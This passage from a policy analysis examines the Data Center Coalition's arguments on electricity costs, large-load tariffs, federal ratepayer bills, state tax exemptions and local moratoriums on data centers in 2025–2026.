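PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated much larger effects. *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (Marshall, 2026) reports the monitor's estimate that data center load in the last two auctions added $13 billion to customers' costs. The monitor called the effects on customers "very large" and "not reversible." It also found that the total cost of wholesale power rose from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 in the first quarter of 2026.

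The monitor and E3 measured different things. The monitor estimated how much less customers would have paid with less data center load. When supply is tight, a small drop in demand can cut the price sharply, so this method gives a large number. E3 divided a single year's increase among several causes, including power plant retirements that would have mattered less if demand had stayed flat. The monitor's method is more useful to a household that wants to know how data centers have affected its bill, while E3's is better suited to judging how much PJM's rules and its shortage of new plants are to blame.

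E3's figure of one half is also out of date. In a footnote, Beer and colleagues say that load growth drove much of the further price increase in the 2026/27 auction. Rivera Rivota and colleagues put the 2026/27 price at $329, close to a cap that Pennsylvania's governor had negotiated, and the following year's price at slightly more. Without the cap, the following year's price would have reached nearly $530. Governors and the White House have since got the cap extended through 2029, which protects customers but weakens the incentive to build power plants.

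The coalition prefers to compare states. In its release, it cites Texas and Virginia, where demand grew quickly and rates rose modestly, and California and New York, where demand fell and prices rose more. The Columbia review confirms the general pattern for 2019 to 2024. Utilities were spending heavily to replace old equipment and protect their systems from storms and wildfires, and states with growing demand could spread those costs over more sales.

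The pattern began to change in 2025, when average residential prices rose at more than twice the rate of inflation and average prices in Virginia and Texas rose even after adjusting for inflation. The review attributes the national rise to several regional causes, so the rise does not prove that data centers were responsible. It does make the older comparison a poor guide to future prices. A Georgia Institute of Technology working paper that Beer and colleagues discuss found that, in counties where its measurements were most reliable, electricity prices rose about 5% after a data center arrived. The median project in those counties was only 10 MW, so the result is weak evidence for the effect of a campus 50 times as large.

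More recent work by the consultancy Brattle suggests that neither side's claim holds in every case. Depending on the circumstances, a large new load can cut other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raise them by as much as 9%, according to *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* (Roberts, 2026). Most of the difference depends on regulators' decisions.

### Large-load tariffs and abandoned projects

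One of those choices is what a utility requires of a large customer before it builds. Under a typical large-load tariff, the customer commits to a set amount of demand for five to 15 years or more and pays for a minimum share of it, often 70% to 90%, whether or not it uses the power. A data center that contracts for 100 MW with an 80% minimum would pay demand charges on 80 MW even if it used only 30 MW. The utility may also require a deposit, charge an exit fee and make the customer pay upfront for its own substation. E3 counted at least 38 new tariffs with such protections since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 or 2026.

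These terms reduce the risk but don't remove it. Power plants and transmission lines can last 40 to 50 years, far longer than the contracts, and a deposit covers only part of what a utility may have spent. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have yet to test many of the tools at scale. They also caution that strict terms may leave less of the benefit of a large new customer to share with everyone else.

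The coalition fought over these terms in Ohio. The utility AEP Ohio had stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio because it lacked the transmission capacity to serve them, and it proposed a tariff that would apply only to data centers. The DCC objected that the utility was singling out one industry, and joined Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in backing a rival settlement. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio sided with AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate. For up to 12 years, new data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the demand they sign up for. They must also show that they can afford it. The decision allowed AEP Ohio to lift its halt on new connections.

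The coalition had a point about equal treatment, because factories can also be delayed. Beer and colleagues cite Intel's chip plant in Ohio, whose delay left AEP Ohio with costs. But data centers made up most of the requests that had overwhelmed the utility, so a commission protecting customers from speculative projects can reasonably begin with the industry proposing them.

### The House letter and the White House pledge

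Twenty House Democrats wrote to Levi about electricity costs on October 28, 2025. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), they cited the Union of Concerned Scientists' estimate and the market monitor's finding that data centers had added $7.3 billion, or 82%, to PJM's costs in a single auction. They asked seven questions, including how the coalition kept new grid costs off household bills and whether Congress should consider minimum usage commitments, separate rate classes or upfront cost recovery, all of which some state tariffs already included. They also wanted contracts that consumers could understand. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the coalition had answered the question about separate rate classes.

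In March 2026 the White House offered the industry a voluntary alternative to legislation, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it, and the list has since grown to 327 organizations. Signers promise to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their data centers and to cover the cost of grid upgrades. They also agree to negotiate separate rates under which they pay for power and infrastructure whether or not they use it. The DCC welcomed the pledge, and so endorsed special terms for data centers when companies accepted them voluntarily.

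The pledge goes further than the coalition's original claim, because new generation would ease the shortage that pushes up capacity prices. But it has no penalties, and Rivera Rivota and colleagues note that companies, utilities and state regulators would have to work out the details. *Data Center Demand Booming, but Supply Is Facing Constraints* (Daneman, 2026) reports that Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the plan unrealistic at an August conference. He argued that wholesale demand and prices will rise if AI companies get all the power they need, and that there is too little capacity for the data centers developers expect to open in the next three years. The market monitor would rather make new data centers wait until there is enough generation to serve them.

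### The Ratepayer Protection Act

The *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 9340, began in June as a bill about large electricity users in general. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat who had signed the letter to Levi, proposed a federal standard under which utilities would recover the full added cost of upgrades from the large customers that needed them. State commissions would have to consider the standard but could reject it. The DCC, Google and Microsoft supported this version.

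Just before the committee vote in July, House leaders narrowed the bill to sites of at least 100 MW used mainly for computing and data storage. Levi objected that the change left Americans "vulnerable to the costs associated with large load growth from other industries" (Davidson 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). Kevin Dempsey, president of the American Iron and Steel Institute, welcomed the change, saying it would let steelmakers keep investing in American manufacturing and jobs.

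Levi was right on the principle, because a steel mill that needs a new substation imposes the same cost as a data center that needs one. Dempsey's argument gives a reason to favor steelmakers but doesn't show that they cause no costs. Lawmakers had a different concern. In *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, Castor (2026) said electric bills had risen more than 18% in a year and a half and that huge data centers could raise them further. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, was facing protests against data centers in his own district.

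The forecasts mostly support the lawmakers' choice of target. Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute about 55% of the growth in peak demand that utilities forecast in 2024 to data centers and 20% to industry and manufacturing. The narrower bill would therefore have left out a substantial source of new demand nationally, though a much smaller one in PJM. Levi identified a real gap, but it was a weak reason to oppose making data centers pay, since states could still have applied the same standard to factories.

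The committee approved the bill 52-0, and the House passed it 417-3 on September 16. In the Senate, an objection blocked Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, from passing it by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that a September 30 motion to take up the bill won 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 it needed. Four Democrats voted in favor. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, accused the other Democrats of denying his party a win before the election. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their costs.

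Schumer's criticism was accurate, since the bill gave states up to two years to consider a standard and then let them decline it. Food & Water Watch's *The “Ratepayer Protection” Act Won’t Protect Us from Data Centers* (2026) adds that the bill covered only a narrow category of utility costs. Even if a state had adopted the standard and charged data centers for upgrades, PJM's capacity market would still have set the same high price for everyone.

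The rival bills would be harder for the coalition to live with, and all of them apply specifically to data centers:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the People Act | Sen. Chris Van Hollen and Rep. Paul Tonko, Democrats | Create a queue for data center loads, charge them for grid upgrades and encourage separate rates |
| GRID Act | Sens. Josh Hawley, Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Keep data centers above 20 MW off the grid unless they show that they do not raise other customers' prices |
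| No Harm Data Centers Act | Rep. Greg Landsman, Democrat | Give FERC sole authority over retail rates for data centers above 50 MW |
| Donalds bill | Rep. Byron Donalds, Republican | Make data centers get energy and water from independent sources |

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Landsman signed the letter to Levi. His bill would also take authority over retail rates for large data centers away from the states, which have always set them. Broadband Breakfast scheduled Levi to discuss ratepayer protection on December 1, 2026, on a panel with one of Landsman's aides and Tony Clark of NARUC, the state regulators' association. Before the event, Broadband Breakfast asked whether the coalition would support a binding federal standard for all large power users. The DCC supported the original H.R. 9340, but that does not show whether it would support such a standard, because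 even the original version would have left the decision to the states.

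## State tax breaks and building bans: the case made to legislatures

State legislatures decide how much sales tax data centers pay, and in 2026 several also considered banning their construction. The DCC argues that data centers bring investment, jobs and local tax revenue, and that a state that taxes or blocks them will lose all three to its neighbors. Some evidence supports each part of that argument, but the jobs figures the coalition uses can't show how many jobs a tax break created.

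### How a sales tax exemption works

Without an exemption, a company pays sales tax on its servers. The combined sales tax rate in Loudoun County is 6%, so $1 billion of equipment would ordinarily carry $60 million in tax. Operators often replace servers after about five years. If a company replaces that equipment three times over 15 years at the same price, the exemption saves it $240 million at a single site, including the tax on the original purchase.

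The sales tax exemption usually leaves local property tax in place. Loudoun County taxes servers every year as business property, so it collects money from equipment on which the state has given up most of the sales tax. A county official and a state budget writer can therefore disagree about whether the tax break for the same data center pays.

Many states exempt factory machinery from sales tax because taxing the machines raises the price of goods that the state will tax again when a customer buys them. Data center companies can reasonably ask for similar treatment. But states usually defend data center exemptions as a way to attract projects, and that argument is weaker the more projects would have come anyway.

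### The jobs figures

The coalition made its general case to Oregon legislators on January 14, 2026. Its presentation, the Data Center Coalition's *Data Centers* (2026), listed heavy capital investment, well-paid jobs, construction work and tax revenue, and said that data centers put little demand on public services. Most of the numbers came from a study that the coalition had commissioned from the accounting and consulting firm PwC:

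| 2023 | United States | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs | 603,900 | 9,310 |
| Total jobs | 4.7 million | 47,690 |
| Total jobs for each direct job | About 7.8 | About 5.1 |

The last row is calculated from the other two. PwC also put the industry's total contribution to federal, state and local taxes at $162.7 billion in 2023, and its contribution to Oregon's state and local taxes at $789 million.

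Totals like these usually come from an input-output model, which traces how spending passes from one industry to another. The model starts with direct jobs in the industry itself. It then adds indirect jobs at suppliers, such as a company that makes cooling equipment, and induced jobs, which are supported by all these workers spending their wages on things like groceries and haircuts. The national ratio is probably higher than Oregon's because an Oregon data center buys much of its equipment from suppliers in other states, and their jobs count toward the national total but not Oregon's.

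This is a standard way to describe how an industry connects to the rest of the economy, but it doesn't show what would happen without the industry. The model counts an electrician's job wiring a data center even though the electrician might otherwise have wired a hospital. It also doesn't separate projects that needed a tax break from those that would have gone ahead without one. To estimate the jobs an exemption created, an economist would have to exclude the projects that didn't need it, then subtract the jobs the state could have supported with the tax it gave up.

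The coalition's local figures are more concrete. In its Oregon presentation, it said that in 2022 Loudoun received $26 in local tax benefit for every $1 it spent on services for data centers, while neighboring Prince William County received $13. The figures came from Mangum Economics, the consultancy whose reports Levi used to oversee. They are plausible because counties tax servers as property, and servers don't add children to local schools. But they leave out the sales tax the state gave up and costs outside the county, such as higher power prices.

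The Data Center Coalition's *Newsroom* has more recent examples. Data centers pay an estimated 57% of property taxes in Quincy, a small city in Washington State. In Covington, Georgia, the city council backed a plan to end property taxes for homeowners and replace the money with revenue from an Amazon site. These benefits matter a great deal to the places that get them, but the coalition chose the examples, and a small town can expect more from one very large taxpayer than a large state can.

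### What Virginia's auditors found

JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, offers a better test of the exemption because it looked at both benefits and costs. In its 2024 report, which Levi cites on electricity rates, it estimated that the data center industry supported about 74,000 jobs in Virginia and added $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. Most of the benefit came from construction. A typical large data center might have 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction and only about 50 once it was running.

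Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million in fiscal 2023. JLARC had earlier estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using it would not have come to the state otherwise. That estimate strongly supports the coalition's claim that companies choose states partly on tax, although nobody could observe those decisions directly. The exemption brought back only about 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar it cost, which JLARC regarded as normal because few economic development incentives pay for themselves.

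The exemption probably brought data centers to Virginia, but it cost the state money. Whether it was worth it depends on how a legislator values construction work and county revenue against other uses of that money. If less than 90% of the investment depended on the exemption, the state got less for its money than JLARC's figures imply.

The DCC's warning about rival states is a good argument to put to a single legislature, but a weaker one for the country as a whole. More than 30 states offer some kind of data center tax exemption, so a state that repeals its own risks losing projects even if the exemption was a bad deal. If all of them repealed together, far fewer projects would have a reason to move.

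### Virginia keeps the exemption and taxes the electricity

Virginia's dispute began in February 2026, when Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, announced that the Senate would try to end the exemption early. The House, which Democrats also controlled, left it in place until its scheduled expiry in 2035, according to the public broadcaster WHRO (2026). Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Break Pushes Virginia Budget Talks Over Deadline* (2026) reports that by March the House was seeking to extend the program with new restrictions. By then, the exemption's value had reached $1.6 billion, apparently for a single year.

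Lawmakers and technology lobbyists negotiated until the last moments of the regular session, WHRO reported, but the legislature adjourned without a budget and had to continue in a special session. In April the coalition promoted in its Newsroom a newspaper column by local economic development officials, who said the Senate's proposal would harm the business climate and lead to job losses in communities like theirs. It also promoted a column by Barbara Comstock, a former Republican member of Congress from Northern Virginia, who credited data centers with keeping costs down for families.

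The House and Governor Abigail Spanberger, also a Democrat, had their own reason to resist repeal, which they thought would break a promise the state had made and damage its reputation with businesses, The Franklin News-Post reported. That concern is serious for sites that companies had already built expecting replacement servers to stay exempt until 2035. It applies much less to sites that nobody has started, and Virginia could have kept the exemption for existing sites while ending it for those not yet started. The coalition's political committee had donated to House leadership committees, but the donations can't show why the House took its position.

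The legislature passed a compromise on June 22 that kept the exemption and created a tax on data centers' electricity use. *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) calls the tax unprecedented. It should raise $600 million a year for two years, according to *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk* (Andrews, 2026). Spanberger said it would make the industry pay "its fair share." Virginia Scope reported that lawmakers later accepted all her budget amendments, which settled the matter for the time being.

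The coalition's side kept the tax break it had fought for, but the new electricity tax takes back some of the savings. If the $1.6 billion is an annual figure, the new tax recovers about 37 cents of every dollar the exemption costs the state. Companies pay sales tax when they buy equipment, so repeal would have affected new sites and operators about to replace their servers. The new tax is charged on electricity use, so a site can owe it even in a year when it buys nothing. Companies with very expensive AI chips may prefer this arrangement, since the exemption saves them more as chip prices rise and the electricity tax doesn't depend on those prices.

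Lucas said she would keep trying to end the exemption, and the electricity tax gives her a precedent for asking data centers to pay more.

### Washington State and the energy fee

ProPublica and *The Seattle Times* found in an investigation that data centers receive some of Washington state's largest corporate tax breaks. Governor Bob Ferguson, a Democrat, responded with an executive order setting up a group to study how data centers affect energy use, tax revenue and jobs.

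The group considered recommending that the state offer its tax breaks statewide and require data centers to generate clean energy in return. It dropped only this one of its nine draft recommendations, according to OPB's *Should Washington’s data centers generate their own clean energy* (2025). The policy director of the NW Energy Coalition, an environmental and consumer alliance, wanted the clean energy requirement but voted against the proposal because it would have expanded the tax breaks.

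A 2026 Washington bill, as first written, would have charged data centers half a cent for each kilowatt-hour they used, raising more than $30 million a year. OPB's *How Washington state lawmakers are trying to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that Dan Diorio, the DCC's vice president of state policy, objected that semiconductor plants and food processors can use just as much electricity. Representative Mary Dye, a Republican from a rural district, argued that a tax would drive investment away from communities with few other opportunities. In February lawmakers adopted her amendment removing the fee.

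The fee would have been small compared with the tax breaks. A 100 MW data center running at full power all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and would have owed about $4.4 million. At Washington's 6.5% state sales tax rate, an exemption on $1 billion of equipment saves $65 million. The coalition still had reason to resist the fee, because a legislature can easily raise a fee once it exists.

Diorio's comparison with factories is the same argument Levi made against the narrowed Ratepayer Protection Act. That argument would be awkward to make in a debate over the tax breaks, because they single out data centers for favorable treatment.

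Levi then took the coalition's case to the governor, writing in the *Washington State Standard* on March 31 that Ferguson had "a critical choice to make on data centers." In its summary, the coalition says that state policies would decide the fate of the infrastructure the technology sector depends on.

### From taxes to building bans

A moratorium stops a data center altogether rather than raising its cost, as a tax does. By mid-2026 opponents were winning some moratoriums. Bisnow reported that voters in Monterey Park, California, had approved a permanent ban, the first such ban passed by ballot measure. It also cited figures from the news outlet Heatmap showing developers had canceled at least 20 projects, worth $41 billion, in the first quarter.

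The proposals differ a good deal in what they would stop and for how long:

| Where | What it covers | Length | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park, California | All data centers | Permanent | Voters approved it in 2026 |
| New York State | New data centers | One year | Legislature passed it in June 2026 |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | Applications for data centers and substations | 10 or 12 months, depending on the report | Supervisors approved it in November 2026 |
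| Virginia | State and local approvals | Three years from July 2027 | A senator proposed it in October 2026 |
| United States | AI data centers above 20 MW with certain equipment, and other large AI sites | Until Congress passes broad AI legislation | Introduced in Congress |

Reason's *The Best Way To Keep Data Centers From Driving Up Electricity Costs* (2026) reported the New York vote and warned that such restrictions would reduce economic activity and jobs. The federal bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* says the bill has gained little support among members of either party who worry about falling behind in AI.

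### Loudoun County's pause

The Loudoun decision mattered most to the coalition symbolically, because the coalition is based in the county and uses its tax revenue as its best example. On July 22 the supervisors voted 6-1 to have staff study a pause while the county rewrote its zoning standards. Juli Briskman, the supervisor who proposed it, said residents had "basically been begging us" to act on unchecked growth, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026).

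The county attorney, Leo Rogers, warned that moratoria are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, as the law firm Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) explains. Virginia's local governments have only the powers the state gives them. w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026) reported that the board asked staff to return on September 15 with a proposal and a legal analysis.

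The supervisors also considered going further, with a resolution that would have put an expiration date on 23 projects exempt from earlier restrictions, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*. The board postponed the vote and asked for legal advice. Its caution made sense, because a developer has a stronger case against a county that cancels a project with permission to proceed than against one that refuses a new application.

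The board approved the pause on November 17. Reports differ on whether it would last 10 months (Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*) or a year (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). The pause also delays approvals for electrical substations, which could affect data centers that have permission to build but still need power. Rogers' earlier advice suggests that a developer might have a good chance of winning a court challenge to the pause.

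### The proposed statewide moratorium

A proposal by State Senator Russet Perry, a Loudoun Democrat, would avoid the county's legal problem because the state can impose bans that a county can't. Starting July 1, 2027, her Senate Bill 843 would stop local governments from approving rezonings, special-use permits, site plans or plans of development for data centers (Scott, 2026, *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*). It would also block state permits and related energy infrastructure (Krishnan, 2026, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*).

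Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026) reports that the bill is meant to allow time to plan for data centers' effects on the grid, transmission lines and customers' bills. Three years is enough to write a plan but usually too short to build a transmission line, so the same transmission shortage could remain when the ban ends. The delayed start would also give developers a strong reason to seek approvals before July 2027.

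Hundreds of people rallied for a moratorium in Richmond in late October, citing energy costs and the environment (Nwoko, 2026, *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers*). In September, Spanberger had criticized the secrecy around data center projects but had not called for a moratorium (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026, *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy*). Perry's bill therefore has a difficult path, even with Democrats in control of both chambers.

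### What opponents want to stop

Opponents of data centers object to more than their electricity use. *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together* (Kolhatkar, 2026), a column in favor of a pause, lists the land they occupy, the water they use for cooling, and the air pollution and heat they produce. People who live nearby also complain about the constant noise of cooling equipment and, at times, backup generators.

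The coalition has a reasonable answer on water. Its Oregon presentation cited JLARC's finding that 83% of Virginia's data centers use no more water than a large office building, which makes a statewide ban hard to justify on water alone. A few heavy users among the remaining 17% can still strain a local supply, but a county can deal with those sites by setting conditions on water use. Averages are less useful for settling concerns about noise and land, which depend almost entirely on how close a building is to someone's home.

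Higher power bills are a poor reason for a local ban. PJM sets capacity prices across large areas, so a data center that moves from Loudoun to the next county still adds to demand on the same grid. Loudoun would lose the tax revenue, and its residents would save little or nothing on electricity. A statewide moratorium in Virginia could reduce demand more, but some projects would presumably move to Pennsylvania or Ohio, which PJM also serves.

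### Levi's alliance with the building trades

Levi responded to the moratorium campaigns in a September 5, 2026 article in *The Hill*, written with Mark McManus, president of the United Association, which represents plumbers and pipefitters. According to the coalition's Newsroom, they argued that blanket bans would put well-paid jobs and major investment at risk and make life less affordable.

The jobs argument is strongest for construction workers. JLARC found that most of the economic benefit comes during construction, so a pause would affect the building trades long before it affected people who work in finished data centers. If developers moved their projects, some of the work would reappear elsewhere, so one state's job losses are a poor measure of the country's. But that wouldn't help construction workers who can't easily leave Virginia.

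Whether data centers make life more affordable depends on where a household lives. A family in Loudoun or Quincy may well save on property tax because of the data centers nearby, but a family elsewhere on the same grid doesn't get that saving and can still pay the higher capacity price. Levi and McManus are probably right that a ban would make life more expensive in some communities that rely on data center revenue, but their claim is much too broad when applied to Americans in general.

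The union alliance gives the coalition people whose wages depend on the next project, which its corporate members can't provide. Don Slaiman of IBEW Local 26, an electricians' union, wrote in *The New York Times* in August that data centers were the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers. Unions have since joined developers in a separate lobbying group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, as Nichols reported.

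Organized labor as a whole is more divided. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides, and argues that construction unions are well placed to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. An electrician and an office worker who fears losing a job to AI can disagree about a data center and both be right about their own interests. The trades may also support construction but ask for conditions that the DCC's members would rather avoid.

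### Public opinion and the 2026 election

The coalition is making these arguments to an increasingly hostile public. Kolhatkar cites polling in which three quarters of Americans opposed data centers in August 2026, up from 42% a year earlier. Opposition grew while the DCC was spending more than ever on lobbying and local campaigns.

DCD's *NBC exit poll* reports that 56% of voters polled in the November 2026 congressional elections called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their decision, and 87% called them a factor of some kind. Democrats were much more likely to say that data centers had influenced their vote.

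These figures measure how much voters said the issue mattered, not which side they took. A union electrician who voted to protect data center work and a neighbor who voted to stop construction could both have called data centers a major factor. People also tend to agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, so the poll probably overstates how many votes data centers decided. Still, state legislators returning in January will have seen the 56%, and most will also have seen the polls on which side the public takes.
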